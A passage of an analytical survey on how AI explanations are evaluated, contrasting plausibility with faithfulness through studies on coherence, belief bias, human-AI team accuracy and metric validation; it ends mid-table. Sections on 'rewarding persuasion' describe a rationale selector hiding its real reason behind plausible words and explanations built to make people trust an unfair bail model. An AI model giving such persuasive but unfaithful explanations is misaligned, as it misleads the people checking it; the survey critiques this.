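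Dembinsky and colleagues have the better case under Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme. The IoU of 0.47 is still a proxy, because the radiologist who outlined the lesion never saw an explanation and nobody tested whether either heatmap helped her. But Jin and colleagues are right that the score depends on particular people. A different radiologist might have drawn a larger outline, and reporting only the IoU hides that possibility.

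*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) takes a third position, classing IoU and the pointing game as measures of faithfulness. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, this is correct only if the data give the model just one way to reach the right answer, which planting a shape in the images can ensure. The same formulas measure plausibility when the reference is a radiologist's outline.

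## Does matching expectations help people understand and accept an explanation?

Dembinsky and colleagues want explanations to agree with what people expect because, they argue, people accept such explanations more readily and find them easier to interpret. An IoU can't test either claim, because both are about how people respond to an explanation when they read it. The main argument for both claims comes from research on how people judge explanations in everyday life and in science.

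### Fitting an explanation into existing beliefs

In *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (1997), the philosopher Paul Thagard sets out a theory of why people accept some explanations and reject others. Its seven principles say when two statements cohere (hold together) or incohere (resist holding together):

- Symmetry: if one statement coheres with another, the other coheres with it.
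- Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and with any other hypotheses that help to explain the same thing. The more hypotheses the explanation needs, the weaker the coherence.
- Analogy: similar explanations of similar facts cohere.
- Data priority: a report of an observation is acceptable to some degree on its own.
- Contradiction: statements that contradict each other incohere.
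- Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere, unless something connects them.
- Acceptability: people accept a statement to the extent that it coheres with the other statements they are considering. A hypothesis becomes less acceptable if much of the relevant evidence remains unexplained.

Thagard also wrote a program, ECHO, that applies these principles. It gives every statement a value between −1 (reject) and 1 (accept). Links between coherent statements pull their values together, links between incoherent ones push them apart, and observations get a constant push upwards. The program updates the values until they stop changing.

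The earlier X-ray classifier, which relied on a hospital's printed label, illustrates this. A radiologist considers whether the classifier relies on the lesion or the label. These two hypotheses compete because either would explain the correct diagnoses. The lesion hypothesis also has support by analogy, because radiologists reach correct diagnoses by looking at lesions. With Thagard's standard settings, the values settle at 0.49 for the lesion hypothesis and −0.15 for the label hypothesis. If someone then covers the label and the output changes, only the label hypothesis explains the change, and the values become 0.24 for the lesion and 0.37 for the label.

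Prior beliefs therefore favour the expected explanation, but evidence can outweigh them. Researchers in explainable AI usually take a stronger claim from the theory. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and summarised Thagard's view as predicting that people are more likely to accept explanations consistent with their prior beliefs. Miller lists coherence with those beliefs, along with simplicity, generality and probability, among the most important criteria people use to judge explanations.

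The best-known experiment Miller cites for Thagard's theory, by Read and Marcus-Newhall, is about simplicity and generality. Participants read about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. They preferred a single explanation for everything (she is pregnant) to three separate ones (she has stopped exercising, has mononucleosis and has a stomach virus). Lombrozo later gave participants figures on how common each illness was. Many still chose the single cause when the separate causes were more likely, although the preference weakened. These results support parts of the theory, but neither experiment compared an expected explanation with an unexpected one.

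*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) is a checklist for describing explanation methods. One of its usability criteria is coherence, meaning consistency with what the user already knows. Sokol and Flach reason that people tend to ignore information that conflicts with their beliefs, so an explanation that uses familiar arguments is more likely to be accepted. They add that coherence requires the system to have a model of what the particular user believes, a condition that automatic scores rarely meet.

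### Vocabulary, form, reasons and output

"Matching expectations" can mean at least four things, which the rejected loan applicant helps to separate (the examples are invented):

| What can match | A match | A mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "You owe 12,000" | "Feature 17 has a value of 1.4" |
| Form | A change that would get the loan approved | A chart of 40 contributions |
| Reasons | Her debts counted against her | Applying at night counted against her |
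| Output | She expected a rejection | She expected an approval |

A designer can change an explanation's vocabulary or form without changing what it claims about the model. "You owe 12,000" and "Feature 17 has a value of 1.4" may describe the same input. But giving different reasons for the decision does change the claim. If applying at night counted against an applicant, an explanation that mentions only her debts is easier to believe but less faithful to the model.

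There is a strong case for matching an explanation's vocabulary to its users', because people can act only on an explanation whose concepts they understand. Sokol and Flach compare an explanation in terms of room temperature with one in terms of the squared sum of a room's temperature and its height, which few people could use even if the model relied on it. They also recommend explaining a medical diagnosis by symptoms the patient can observe instead of the underlying biology. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users found technical explanations unintelligible even when they were correct, and wanted concrete examples linked to the care context.

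Translating an explanation into the user's words carries a risk, though. An expert interviewed for the same work pointed out that generative AI can add false statements, and also true ones that played no part in the original classification. Suppose a model predicts sepsis from a high heart rate, and a language model rewrites this as "the patient's body is fighting an infection". The new sentence may be true of the patient, but it leaves out the heart rate, which the model used. One safeguard is to check that both wordings imply the same answer to a question such as "would the prediction change if the heart rate were normal?"

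Miller describes an experiment by Vasilyeva and colleagues on the form of explanations. Some participants had to find out what caused organisms' traits, others sorted organisms into groups, and others said what the traits were for. Participants rated explanations more highly when the type of explanation suited their task, but the ratings don't show that they understood more. Sokol and Flach give a similar example from banking, where applicants would rather hear that they have too many loans than that they are the wrong age, because they can repay a loan.

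*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that plausibility depends on the expertise and background of the person judging, and that ambiguous tasks can have several valid explanations. Scores such as IoU and token-level F1 measure whether an explanation's reasons match people's reasons, and almost entirely ignore its vocabulary and form. The argument for matching expectations is weakest when it comes to reasons.

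Teaching is the best practical case for giving users the reasons they expect. A trainee radiologist who uses the X-ray classifier to learn about lung disease needs explanations that mention lesions, because hearing about the hospital's label would teach her nothing about medicine. But an explanation that pointed to the lesion would mislead her about the classifier, and she might then use it at another hospital. She needs a different classifier that relies on lesions, so that accurate explanations of its predictions also teach her about the disease.

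### An expected explanation can be uninformative

Sokol and Flach list novelty directly after coherence. They advise against mundane or expected explanations and suggest using surprising characteristics, such as a rare feature value, to direct the user's attention. They recognise a trade-off, and propose telling users something new that is consistent with their beliefs, as long as those beliefs are correct.

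Research on conversation supports the demand that explanations tell people something new. Miller reports an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants chose unusual facts that they thought the listener didn't know. Similarly, people explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by a faulty seal and leave out the oxygen in the atmosphere, which the fire also needed, because everyone already knows about it.

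A formal account by Halpern and Pearl, which Miller also describes, represents what a person knows as the set of situations they consider possible. An explanation helps by ruling some of them out. Suppose a bank clerk thinks the model rejected an applicant because of her debts, her income or her time in the job. Learning that it was her debts rules out the other two. If the explanation method always named debts because clerks expect it to, its explanation would rule out neither.

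Coherence and novelty conflict less if we separate users' beliefs about the subject from their beliefs about the model. Suppose an explanation shows that a classifier identifies wolves by the snow behind them. This is consistent with everything zoologists know about wolves, but it contradicts the assumption that the classifier recognises wolves as people do. That assumption is an analogy in Thagard's sense, and correcting it may be the most useful thing an explanation can do.

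*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) proposes a standard that suits this purpose better. An explanation succeeds if the person's mental model of the behaviour is coherent, meaning that further observations of the behaviour don't contradict it. If the classifier later calls a husky in the snow a wolf, the explanation "it looks for snow" succeeds and "it looks at the ears" fails, however natural it sounded at first.

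### A bee recognised by its flower

Jin and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that people can understand only plausible explanations. In their example, a classifier has to tell bees from flies. One explanation is a heatmap that marks the area around the insect instead of the insect, and a viewer can't work out what the mark means. Another adds a caption saying that the marked region shows a flower. The viewer can now understand that the classifier labels the insect a bee because there is a flower. The explanation still has a low plausibility score because people wouldn't identify a bee this way.

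Of the four kinds of match, the caption improves vocabulary and form but leaves the reasons as unexpected as before. This refutes the claim that understanding always requires expected reasons. Jin and colleagues also say that plausible features are sufficient for understanding, which is harder to accept because they concede that some ambiguity remains even when a heatmap closely matches people's marks. For example, a heatmap over a bee's body doesn't show whether the classifier used the stripes or the wings.

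One defense of plausibility is that people might find the captioned explanation more convincing than the bare heatmap, so plausibility and understanding would rise together. Jin and colleagues largely accept this, and say in a note that their argument applies mainly to scores computed from marked features. But the defense works only if "plausible" is used broadly to mean "clear". It is not a reason to prefer a heatmap for overlapping with a human rationale.

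### Experiments on belief bias

The bee example is an argument without participants, but research on belief bias provides evidence from people. Belief bias is people's tendency to judge a statement by whether they already believe it instead of by its logic. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats, although both are valid.

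González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, suspected that belief bias distorts forward simulation. If a model is usually right, participants can predict its output by answering the question themselves, without using the explanation. Lage and colleagues had avoided this problem by writing about aliens. González and colleagues instead tested people on two versions of the language model BERT that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. One usually gave the right answer. The other followed a strange rule of taking the last word of the question and choosing the first place where it appears in the passage.

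González and colleagues recruited 123 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each about 35 questions. Participants selected the words they thought the model would choose, then saw its actual answer. Some saw no explanation, and others saw the ten most important words according to either the gradient or integrated gradients. The table leaves out each person's first 15 questions, which the researchers treated as practice.

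| Model | Explanation | Participant chose the model's answer | Participant chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | None | 45% | 46% |
| Usually right | Gradient | 79% | 81% |
| Usually right | Integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Strange rule | None | 16% | 48% |
| Strange rule | Gradient | 69% | 6% |
| Strange rule | Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |

Without explanations, participants never learned the strange rule, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. They kept choosing the right answer far more often than the model's. With highlighted words, they predicted the model much better, although the words pointed to reasons that nobody would expect. People can evidently use an explanation that contradicts their beliefs. It is less clear that participants understood the rule, because the highlighted words were often close to the model's answer and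 they could have used the words to find it without knowing why the model chose it.

The better explanation method also depended on whether the model behaved as people expected. Integrated gradients did better for the model that was usually right, while the gradient did better by 11 percentage points for the strange rule. A researcher who tested only the accurate model, as most earlier studies had done, would have picked the method that was less helpful when people's expectations were wrong.

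González and colleagues made the test harder by adding sentences that distract models but not people. Participants who saw gradient explanations of the usually accurate model then chose the right answer 60% of the time and the model's answer 49% of the time. They seem to have relied on their own reading of the passage when the model's answer conflicted with it.

In a second experiment, 48 participants judged which of two models would perform better in real-world use. They saw highlighted words from both models for the same question. Random guessing would be right half the time.

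| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model and strange rule | 89% | 95% |
| Accurate model and a moderately worse one | 85% | 52% |

When one model was obviously odd, both the gradient and integrated gradients worked, with no statistically significant difference between them. When both models behaved more or less as people expected, integrated gradients was nearly useless. In that comparison, half of the comments from participants who saw its highlights called the words irrelevant, compared with about 15% for the gradient. The participants had no way to tell a poor explanation from a true but unexpected one, and González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients was more faithful and would have been more useful to an engineer.

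These models are far weaker than those of 2026, but forward simulation still has the same difficulty. The better a model's answers match what people would say, the less the test shows about whether anyone used the explanation. Including some cases where the model behaves unexpectedly, as González and colleagues did, would help with new models too. Language models can now also explain their own outputs in fluent prose, which *From Plausible to Actionable* describes as highly plausible but questionably faithful.

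### When the output itself is a surprise

Whether people want an explanation depends on whether they expected the output. Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, showed 181 participants the outputs of a text classifier. Some explanations were factual (why the classifier assigned a class) and others were counterfactual (why it assigned that class instead of another). Research on everyday conversation suggested that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and counterfactual ones would suit surprising outputs.

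Only half of this prediction held. Factual explanations were appropriate when the output matched what participants expected. When it didn't, neither factual nor counterfactual explanations seemed appropriate, although the counterfactual ones appeared to contain some of what people needed. Knowing that a user is surprised is therefore not enough to choose a good explanation for them.

In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people what explanations they wanted, with one group choosing from a list and another answering in their own words. When the output was as expected, most wanted no explanation, and the rest preferred to hear which features of the input had led to it. When the output was unexpected, people who chose from the list agreed less with each other, while those who wrote their own answers slightly favoured an explanation of how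 the system's internal workings had produced the output. The way people were asked evidently affected their answers, so these preferences are a weak basis for a design rule. Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations* describes a project led by Riveiro to model what users expect and test tailored explanations with clinicians and teachers.

Giving people only the explanations they ask for would also leave some faults hidden. The X-ray classifier gets the diagnosis right at the hospital whose label it learned, so a radiologist there would see the output she expected and probably want no explanation. If she did see a heatmap and it looked plausible, she might not investigate further. *Sensible AI* (2022) argues from research on how people make sense of events that they settle for a plausible explanation rather than search for the accurate one. In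 its example, a model that relies on spurious correlations produces a heatmap marking areas inside the lungs as evidence of COVID-19. Those areas look reasonable, so a radiologist may not examine them closely. She would then have accepted the explanation without learning how the model works, although *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that users want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct.

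## Does matching expectations show that the explanation or the model is right?

A strange heatmap can't show whether the model or the explanation method is at fault, and a sensible-looking one can hide faults in both. For the earlier X-ray classifier, which could use either the lesion or the hospital's printed label, there are four combinations:

| Classifier relies on | Heatmap marks | Faithful? | Plausible? | What needs fixing |
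|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Lesion | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Lesion | A rib | No | No | The explanation method |
| Label | Label | Yes | No | The classifier |
| Label | Lesion | No | Yes | Both |

If the heatmap marks the lesion, either the classifier and the explanation method both work or both are at fault. A radiologist who sees only the heatmap can't tell which. Someone has to test the classifier, for example by covering the label in the image and checking whether the output changes.

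Wang and Wang point out that plausibility scores compare an explanation with prior knowledge that doesn't depend on the model, so the scores can't separate these cases either.

Plausibility might still be a rough guide to faithfulness, since a well-trained model will often rely on the same things as people. A plausibility score can rule out a method that marks random regions, but it favours a method that imitates people over one that is faithful. Suppose the classifier uses the lesion in 90 of 100 X-rays and the label in the other ten (invented numbers). A perfectly faithful method marks the lesion in 90. A program that finds lesions without using the classifier marks it in all 100, so it gets a better plausibility score, but it is wrong about the ten X-rays where the classifier used the label, which an auditor would want to find.

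### Rewarding persuasion

Jacovi and Goldberg credit the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness partly to Bernease Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). They note that some researchers call plausibility "persuasiveness". That name makes the objection easier to see, because a persuasiveness score rises when an explanation convinces more people, whether or not the explanation is true.

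They also advise against using human-provided right answers to test faithfulness, because an explanation method has to work for wrong outputs too. For example, a model might classify the earlier review, "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and the music wonderful", as negative because of "drags". The human rationale for the right answer contains "superb" and "wonderful". An explanation that highlights "drags" is faithful but gets an F1 of zero, while one that highlights the praise scores well but doesn't explain the error.

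*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) extended the argument by examining text classifiers in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor sees only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. But the selector reads the whole text and may already have determined the prediction.

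One invented example is a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector trained to imitate human rationales could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass on "disappointed" so that the predictor reaches the same answer. A reader would see a sensible reason and never learn that the country's name had determined the prediction. Training the selector to choose words that people expect makes this concealment possible.

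Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether selections could carry hidden information in practice by training another model to predict the classifier's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On news stories in four categories, this model was right 35 to 42% of the time for three different classifiers, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that the selections contained information a reader would be unlikely to notice, though Jacovi and Goldberg concede that it doesn't prove the predictors used the positions.

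In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested whether explanations could persuade 47 law students to trust a model that made unfair bail decisions. According to *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), the experiment found that explanations that avoided sensitive features such as gender and race could mislead people into trusting a model more.

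An explanation can leave out race and still reproduce most of a model's outputs if another feature is closely related to race. For example, in a city where people of different races live in different districts, "lives in the north" might predict nearly the same decisions as race would. Checking the explanation against the model's outputs would not reveal the omission. But Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead people, so their experiment can't show how often a method chosen for its plausibility would mislead them by accident.

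### Eight reasons and eight answers

Jin and colleagues make the most detailed case against plausibility in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (revised May 2025). They want researchers to stop using plausibility to choose or improve explanation methods. They argue that models make errors and learn shortcuts, and that one of the main purposes of an explanation is to expose these. They compare explanations to opposition parties and peer reviewers, which are less useful if they have an incentive to reassure.

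They then attribute eight reasons to people who defend plausibility, and answer each one:

| Reason for using plausibility | Answer |
|---|---|
| People judge each other's explanations this way | An explanation of a model is a check on the model, so approval is the wrong measure |
| Human explanations are the right answer to aim for | The right answer is how the model reached its output |
| Plausible explanations indicate better outputs | Nobody can assume this link without testing it |
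| Plausible explanations indicate that the model learned the features people use | This is a reason to train the model better, not to choose a particular explanation method |
| They make the system more transparent | Faithfulness measures transparency |
| They increase trust | They increase trust in wrong outputs too, which can later destroy trust in the system |
| They help people and models perform better together | They can't if plausibility is unrelated to whether the output is right |
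| They are easier to understand | Explanations can be understandable in other ways |

Dembinsky and colleagues define plausibility more broadly, to include expectations about the explanation method itself, such as the expectation that it should give different explanations for different inputs. None of the eight answers applies to that expectation, which doesn't require the model to reason as people do.

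The answer about the right reference is the strongest, because an explanation is a claim about the model and a radiologist's outline contains no information about the model. The answer about transparency is also correct, but the supporting argument proves less than it seems to. In Jin and colleagues' diagram, the model and the explanation method produce the explanation, and a separate calculation then gives each score. Once the explanation is fixed, neither score affects the other. Across many explanations, though, the two scores can still rise and fall together, because models learn from data that people labelled and may pick up some of the same reasons. Researchers would have to measure how closely the scores are related.

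Jin and colleagues distinguish trust in a single output from trust in the whole system. They accept that a plausible explanation increases trust in the output. For trust in the system, they rely on theories of trust between people, in which trust develops as repeated experience makes someone's behaviour predictable. An explanation should therefore lower trust in doubtful outputs, so that users learn when to rely on the model.

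Their warning that misleading explanations eventually destroy trust depends on users discovering the errors. A judge who refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial. In such cases, misplaced trust could last for years, which strengthens the ethical objection even though the predicted loss of trust doesn't happen.

### Plausible explanations of wrong outputs

Jin and colleagues define a misleading explanation as a plausible explanation for a wrong output. In their example, a model is right 90% of the time, and a method that gives more plausible explanations makes doctors accept the model's outputs in an additional 5% of cases. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the output is right, a tenth of those extra acceptances will be errors, or 0.5% of all cases.

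By the same calculation, doctors newly accept a right output in 4.5% of cases. Whether patients benefit depends on what the doctors would otherwise have decided. Over 1,000 cases, doctors accept 50 more outputs, of which 45 are right. If they would have got only 35 of those 50 cases right by themselves, they do better by accepting. Jin and colleagues object to trading ethics against performance in this way. They add that such a method can at most match the accuracy of the model alone, which a hospital could get without any explanations.

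A useful explanation method has to do more than get users to accept more outputs. In this invented example, a model produces 1,000 outputs, 800 of them right, and users accept every output that comes with a plausible explanation. Method A gives plausible explanations for 95% of right outputs and 95% of wrong ones. Method B does so for 90% of right outputs but only 30% of wrong ones. The last row assumes that users who reject an output and decide for themselves are right 70% of the time.

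| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with plausible explanations | 950 | 780 |
| Right outputs accepted | 760 | 720 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 190 | 60 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are right | 80% | 92% |
| Accuracy of users and model together | 79.5% | 87.4% |

A plausibility score averaged over all outputs would favour method A over method B, by 95% to 78%. But the model alone is right 80% of the time, and users do slightly worse than that with A and much better with B. The benefit comes from explanations being more plausible for right outputs than for wrong ones, and the average doesn't measure that difference.

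### Two theorems about people and models

Jin and colleagues generalise this in two theorems. Let h be a person's accuracy alone, m the model's accuracy alone and t their accuracy together. The person accepts a share a of the model's right outputs and a share b of its wrong ones, and decides for herself when she rejects an output. If her own judgement is equally accurate whether the model is right or wrong, then

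t = h + m(1 − h)a − h(1 − m)b

The first product is the share of cases in which the model corrects an error she would have made. The second is the share in which she abandons a right answer because of the model.

The first theorem says that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, the pair can't do better than the more accurate of the two. In that case a equals b, and the formula reduces to

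t = (1 − a)h + a × m

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the pair does better than either alone:

if h ≥ m: a > b × h(1 − m) / (m(1 − h))

if m > h: a > b × h(1 − m) / (m(1 − h)) + (m − h) / (m(1 − h))

In the example, h is 0.7 and m is 0.8, so the second condition applies and becomes a > 0.58b + 0.42. Method B meets this condition because its a is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.59, while method A falls short with an a of 0.95 against a threshold of 0.97. Jin and colleagues conclude that explanations of right outputs must be more plausible on average than explanations of wrong ones.

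The mathematics is sound, but the first theorem doesn't show that choosing a method for its plausibility prevents people and models from doing better together. Jin and colleagues reason that plausibility must be unrelated to whether the output is right because its definition doesn't mention correctness. But two things can be related even if neither is defined in terms of the other, as when taller people tend to weigh more. For example, if a classifier makes most of its errors when it relies on the label, a faithful heatmap will look odd mainly when the output is wrong.

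The theorems also assume that plausibility alone determines whether people accept an output. Suppose a doctor knows the answer in 700 of 1,000 cases, can tell which ones those are, and accepts the model's output in the other 300. If the model is right in 80% of those 300, together they get 940 cases right, far more than either would alone. They could do this even if the explanations didn't help her tell right outputs from wrong ones. The theorems show only that such explanations add nothing for someone who relies solely on them.

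### Faithfulness has to come first

Neither theorem mentions faithfulness. The imaginary heatmap of random words and punctuation that Jacovi and Goldberg described would satisfy the second theorem perfectly.

Jin and colleagues exclude such heatmaps by requiring an explanation method to pass a faithfulness test before anyone considers its other properties. This is the right order, but their proposal then depends on tests that can disagree. If one method scores better on comprehensiveness and another on sufficiency, the requirement doesn't specify which one has passed.

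Faithfulness can also conflict with their goal of fewer misleading explanations. Suppose the classifier examines a harmless lesion and wrongly calls it cancer. A faithful heatmap marks the lesion, which is also where a radiologist would look. By their definition this explanation is misleading, although it accurately shows what the classifier examined. Marking a different area would warn the radiologist but misrepresent what the classifier did.

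Jin and colleagues argue from logic that a wrong conclusion with plausible reasons is always invalid. True premises do guarantee a true conclusion in a deductive argument, but diagnosis isn't deductive, and a careful doctor can examine the right evidence and still be wrong. A faithful heatmap may therefore not reveal the error. The radiologist would need other information, such as how uncertain the classifier is. An earlier version of Jin and colleagues' paper also suggests using this uncertainty to help people and models work together.

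### What their data can support

Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study of 35 neurosurgeons to test whether plausible explanations increase acceptance. Each surgeon graded brain tumours as high or low on 25 scans, both before and after seeing the model's grade with a heatmap. They also rated how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. Jin and colleagues report that the results support the link between plausibility and trust in individual outputs.

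They used agreement between the surgeon's final decision and the model as a sign of trust, though they admit it is a weak one. A surgeon who had chosen the same grade from the start also counted as agreeing. She may even have rated the heatmap as highly plausible because she already agreed with the grade. Scans on which a surgeon first disagreed with the model and then changed her mind would give clearer evidence of trust.

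In their second analysis, which used data from an earlier computational study, they found that choosing an explanation method by plausibility can make misleading explanations more likely. This analysis is closer to practice than the theorem because it used real explanation methods. Results from a simulation were also consistent with both theorems, but a simulation can't show whether doctors behave as the theorems assume.

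Jin and colleagues recommend keeping the number of misleading explanations below a threshold and telling users how likely such explanations are. An earlier version of the paper compares this with a medicine label, which lists side effects as well as uses. Developers could adopt this recommendation without accepting the rest of the argument. They would only have to report plausibility separately for right and wrong outputs, as in the table for methods A and B, instead of as a single average.

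### Changing the model instead

If people want a model to use the reasons they expect, developers can train it to do so. Jin and colleagues cite *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), in which Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez trained models by constraining their explanations. For the X-ray classifier, developers could penalize the model during training whenever its explanation gave importance to the corner with the hospital's label. The aim is for the classifier to stop using the label, so that a faithful heatmap marks the lesion.

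This answers the defenders' claim that plausible explanations indicate better learning. The improvement is in the model, and the explanation method only shows it. A different method applied to the old classifier could produce the same heatmap without changing how the classifier works.

Jin and colleagues want explanations to become more plausible only because the model has improved. They say a correlation coefficient should not exceed 1, which is true of every correlation, so they presumably mean a slope. Plausibility should then rise no faster than the probability of a correct output. This rule is hard to apply because the slope depends on the scale used for plausibility.

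Because the penalty acts on the explanation, a classifier might learn to produce a better-looking heatmap while still using the label, just as a model trained on deletion scores might learn to lose confidence when it sees black pixels. Developers can check for this by swapping the labels between hospitals. If the outputs change, the classifier still relies on the labels, even if the heatmap doesn't mark them.

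### When a mismatch is useful

Once we know that an explanation is faithful, its disagreement with human expectations is informative about the model. This rules out the two rows in the table of four combinations where the heatmap is unfaithful, so a heatmap that highlights the label points to a fault in the classifier. Jin and colleagues accept this use of plausibility as a step towards finding biases or checking decisions.

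A mismatch can also lead to a discovery. If a classifier correctly predicts a disease from a part of the lung that radiologists ignore, it may have found a new sign of the disease or another shortcut. A plausibility score would rate the explanation poorly in both cases. Researchers could look for the same sign in X-rays from other hospitals, where a shortcut would probably fail.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* takes a more favourable view of plausibility, arguing that users may benefit more from explanations that suit their context than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm. None of its users asked to understand the algorithm's mechanics, and it concludes that measures of fidelity address the wrong kind of understanding. The users' answers justify leaving out technical detail, but not giving a false account of why the model gave its output. An expert interviewed for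 the same work warned that a false explanation could be fatal in medicine.

Plausibility is a more reasonable criterion when the text is meant to justify an answer and isn't presented as an account of the model. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a rubric for grading written explanations, acknowledges that judging plausibility might encourage deception. It still lets evaluators mark down a justification if they find its evidence implausible, and says that the rubric isn't meant to judge truth. At the bank, a loan officer who reads that an applicant owes too much can look up the debt and decide whether it is a good reason to refuse the loan. To learn whether the model refused it for that reason, she would have to change the debt figure and run the model again.

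## Do automatic scores agree with people's judgements?

A plausibility score such as IoU compares an explanation with marks that people made in advance, so it doesn't measure what anyone thinks of the explanation. Researchers have to show people explanations and compare their judgements with the automatic scores. Agreement validates the score as a proxy for people's opinions of an explanation, but not for how well they perform a task with it.

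### What a fair comparison needs

Automatic scores and people's judgements have to cover the same explanations. If a program scores 1,000 explanations and people judge 20 hand-picked ones, any disagreement may come from the choice of examples.

The human judgements also have to be reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the explanations, with the rest coming from differences between raters and from chance. It limits the correlation that a study can find:

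observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of score)

A score that always gives the same result for the same explanation has a reliability of 1. If the averaged ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect score will correlate with them at only √0.5, or about 0.71. A true correlation of 0.60 will appear as 0.42.

Averaging over more raters raises this ceiling. If r is the reliability of one person's rating, the average of k people's ratings has a reliability of

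k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.1, nine raters give a reliability of 0.5. Thirty-six give 0.8, which lifts the ceiling to 0.89.

Adding raters doesn't make up for having too few explanations. If a study finds a correlation of 0.40 between an automatic score and people's ratings across 30 explanations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.66, so the score could be nearly useless or fairly good.

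Researchers must also choose whether to compare single explanations or methods. If average scores rank methods in the same order as people's average ratings, the score is useful for choosing a method, even if it can't tell a good explanation from a bad one by the same method. But a hospital that wants to withhold poor explanations from doctors needs a score that works on single explanations.

Studies that compare methods usually compare very few. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 between people and an automatic judge across five language models. Neither was statistically significant, and even a correlation of 0.90 would not have been significant with only five models.

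Large differences in quality between the texts being scored can make an automatic score look better than it is. *SQuALITY* (2022), a study of text summaries, found that every automatic score correlated substantially with human judgements across a pool of summaries by people and models. This was because the judges preferred the human-written summaries, which also got higher automatic scores. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) therefore recommends testing scores on the best current systems, which are likely to be similar in quality.

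### The case of topic models

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Users read the top words of each group, such as "album, band, music, song, released", to learn what a large collection of text is about. Researchers originally judged these models by how well they predicted text they had not been trained on.

In 2009, Chang and colleagues tested whether a topic model's fit agreed with human judgement. They gave people the top words of a topic plus one intruder from another topic, and asked them to pick the odd one out. In "painting, paintings, casualties, painter, literary, poems", the intruder "casualties" is easy to spot because the other words belong together. According to *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021), the study found that fit was negatively related to people's judgements of the topics.

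Researchers then looked for a better automatic score. The one that became standard, NPMI, measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

NPMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] / −log P(a, b)

P is the share of short stretches of text that contain the word or words. Suppose two words each appear in 1% of stretches. If they always appear together, their NPMI is 1. If they appear together in 0.1% of stretches, it is 0.33, and if they do so in 0.01%, as expected by chance, it is 0. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

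In 2014, Lau and colleagues found that scores of this kind correlated with human judgements, especially when averaged over all of a model's topics. Researchers who developed new models then stopped asking people to judge the topics. Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers that claimed more coherent topics from models built with neural networks than from earlier models, and found that none included a systematic human evaluation.

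Hoyle and colleagues therefore repeated the validation with one classical model and two neural ones. Each produced 50 topics from Wikipedia and 50 from *The New York Times*. At least 15 crowdworkers judged each topic in each of two tasks, finding the intruder and rating how related the words were on a three-point scale. D-VAE, one of the neural models, clearly scored highest on NPMI. People also did better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics, but they rated the words in the classical model's topics as more related.

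For individual topics, NPMI computed from Wikipedia correlated with people's judgements at 0.36 to 0.48. Noise can't explain most of the shortfall, because each person's judgements correlated with the average of the others' at 0.75.

Hoyle and colleagues also drew pairs of random sets of 50 topics and treated each set as the output of a different model. Depending on the score and the data, 19 to 48% of the significant differences in automatic scores corresponded to no meaningful difference in human judgements.

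One cause was that the scores favoured obscure topics. People knew the words in over 90% of cases for the other two models but only 70% for D-VAE. The human tests had faults too. Only 23% of people found the intruder in a topic containing "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", although those words make sense together to anyone who knows the newspaper's property listings. Leaving out people who didn't know the words improved D-VAE's results, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

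Neural models developed after the 2014 validation reached much higher NPMI values than any in that study, and nobody had checked whether higher values in that range still meant better topics. A faithfulness or plausibility score validated on one family of explanation methods may also be unreliable when researchers apply it to a new one.

### Seven measures for counterfactuals

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested common measures of counterfactual explanations. The table applies these measures to the rejected loan applicant, whom the bank would have approved if their debts had been 7,000 instead of 12,000. The probabilities and distances are invented, and a difference of 5,000 in debt counts as a distance of 0.25.

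| Measure | Calculation | Better if | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of changed features | Low | 1 |
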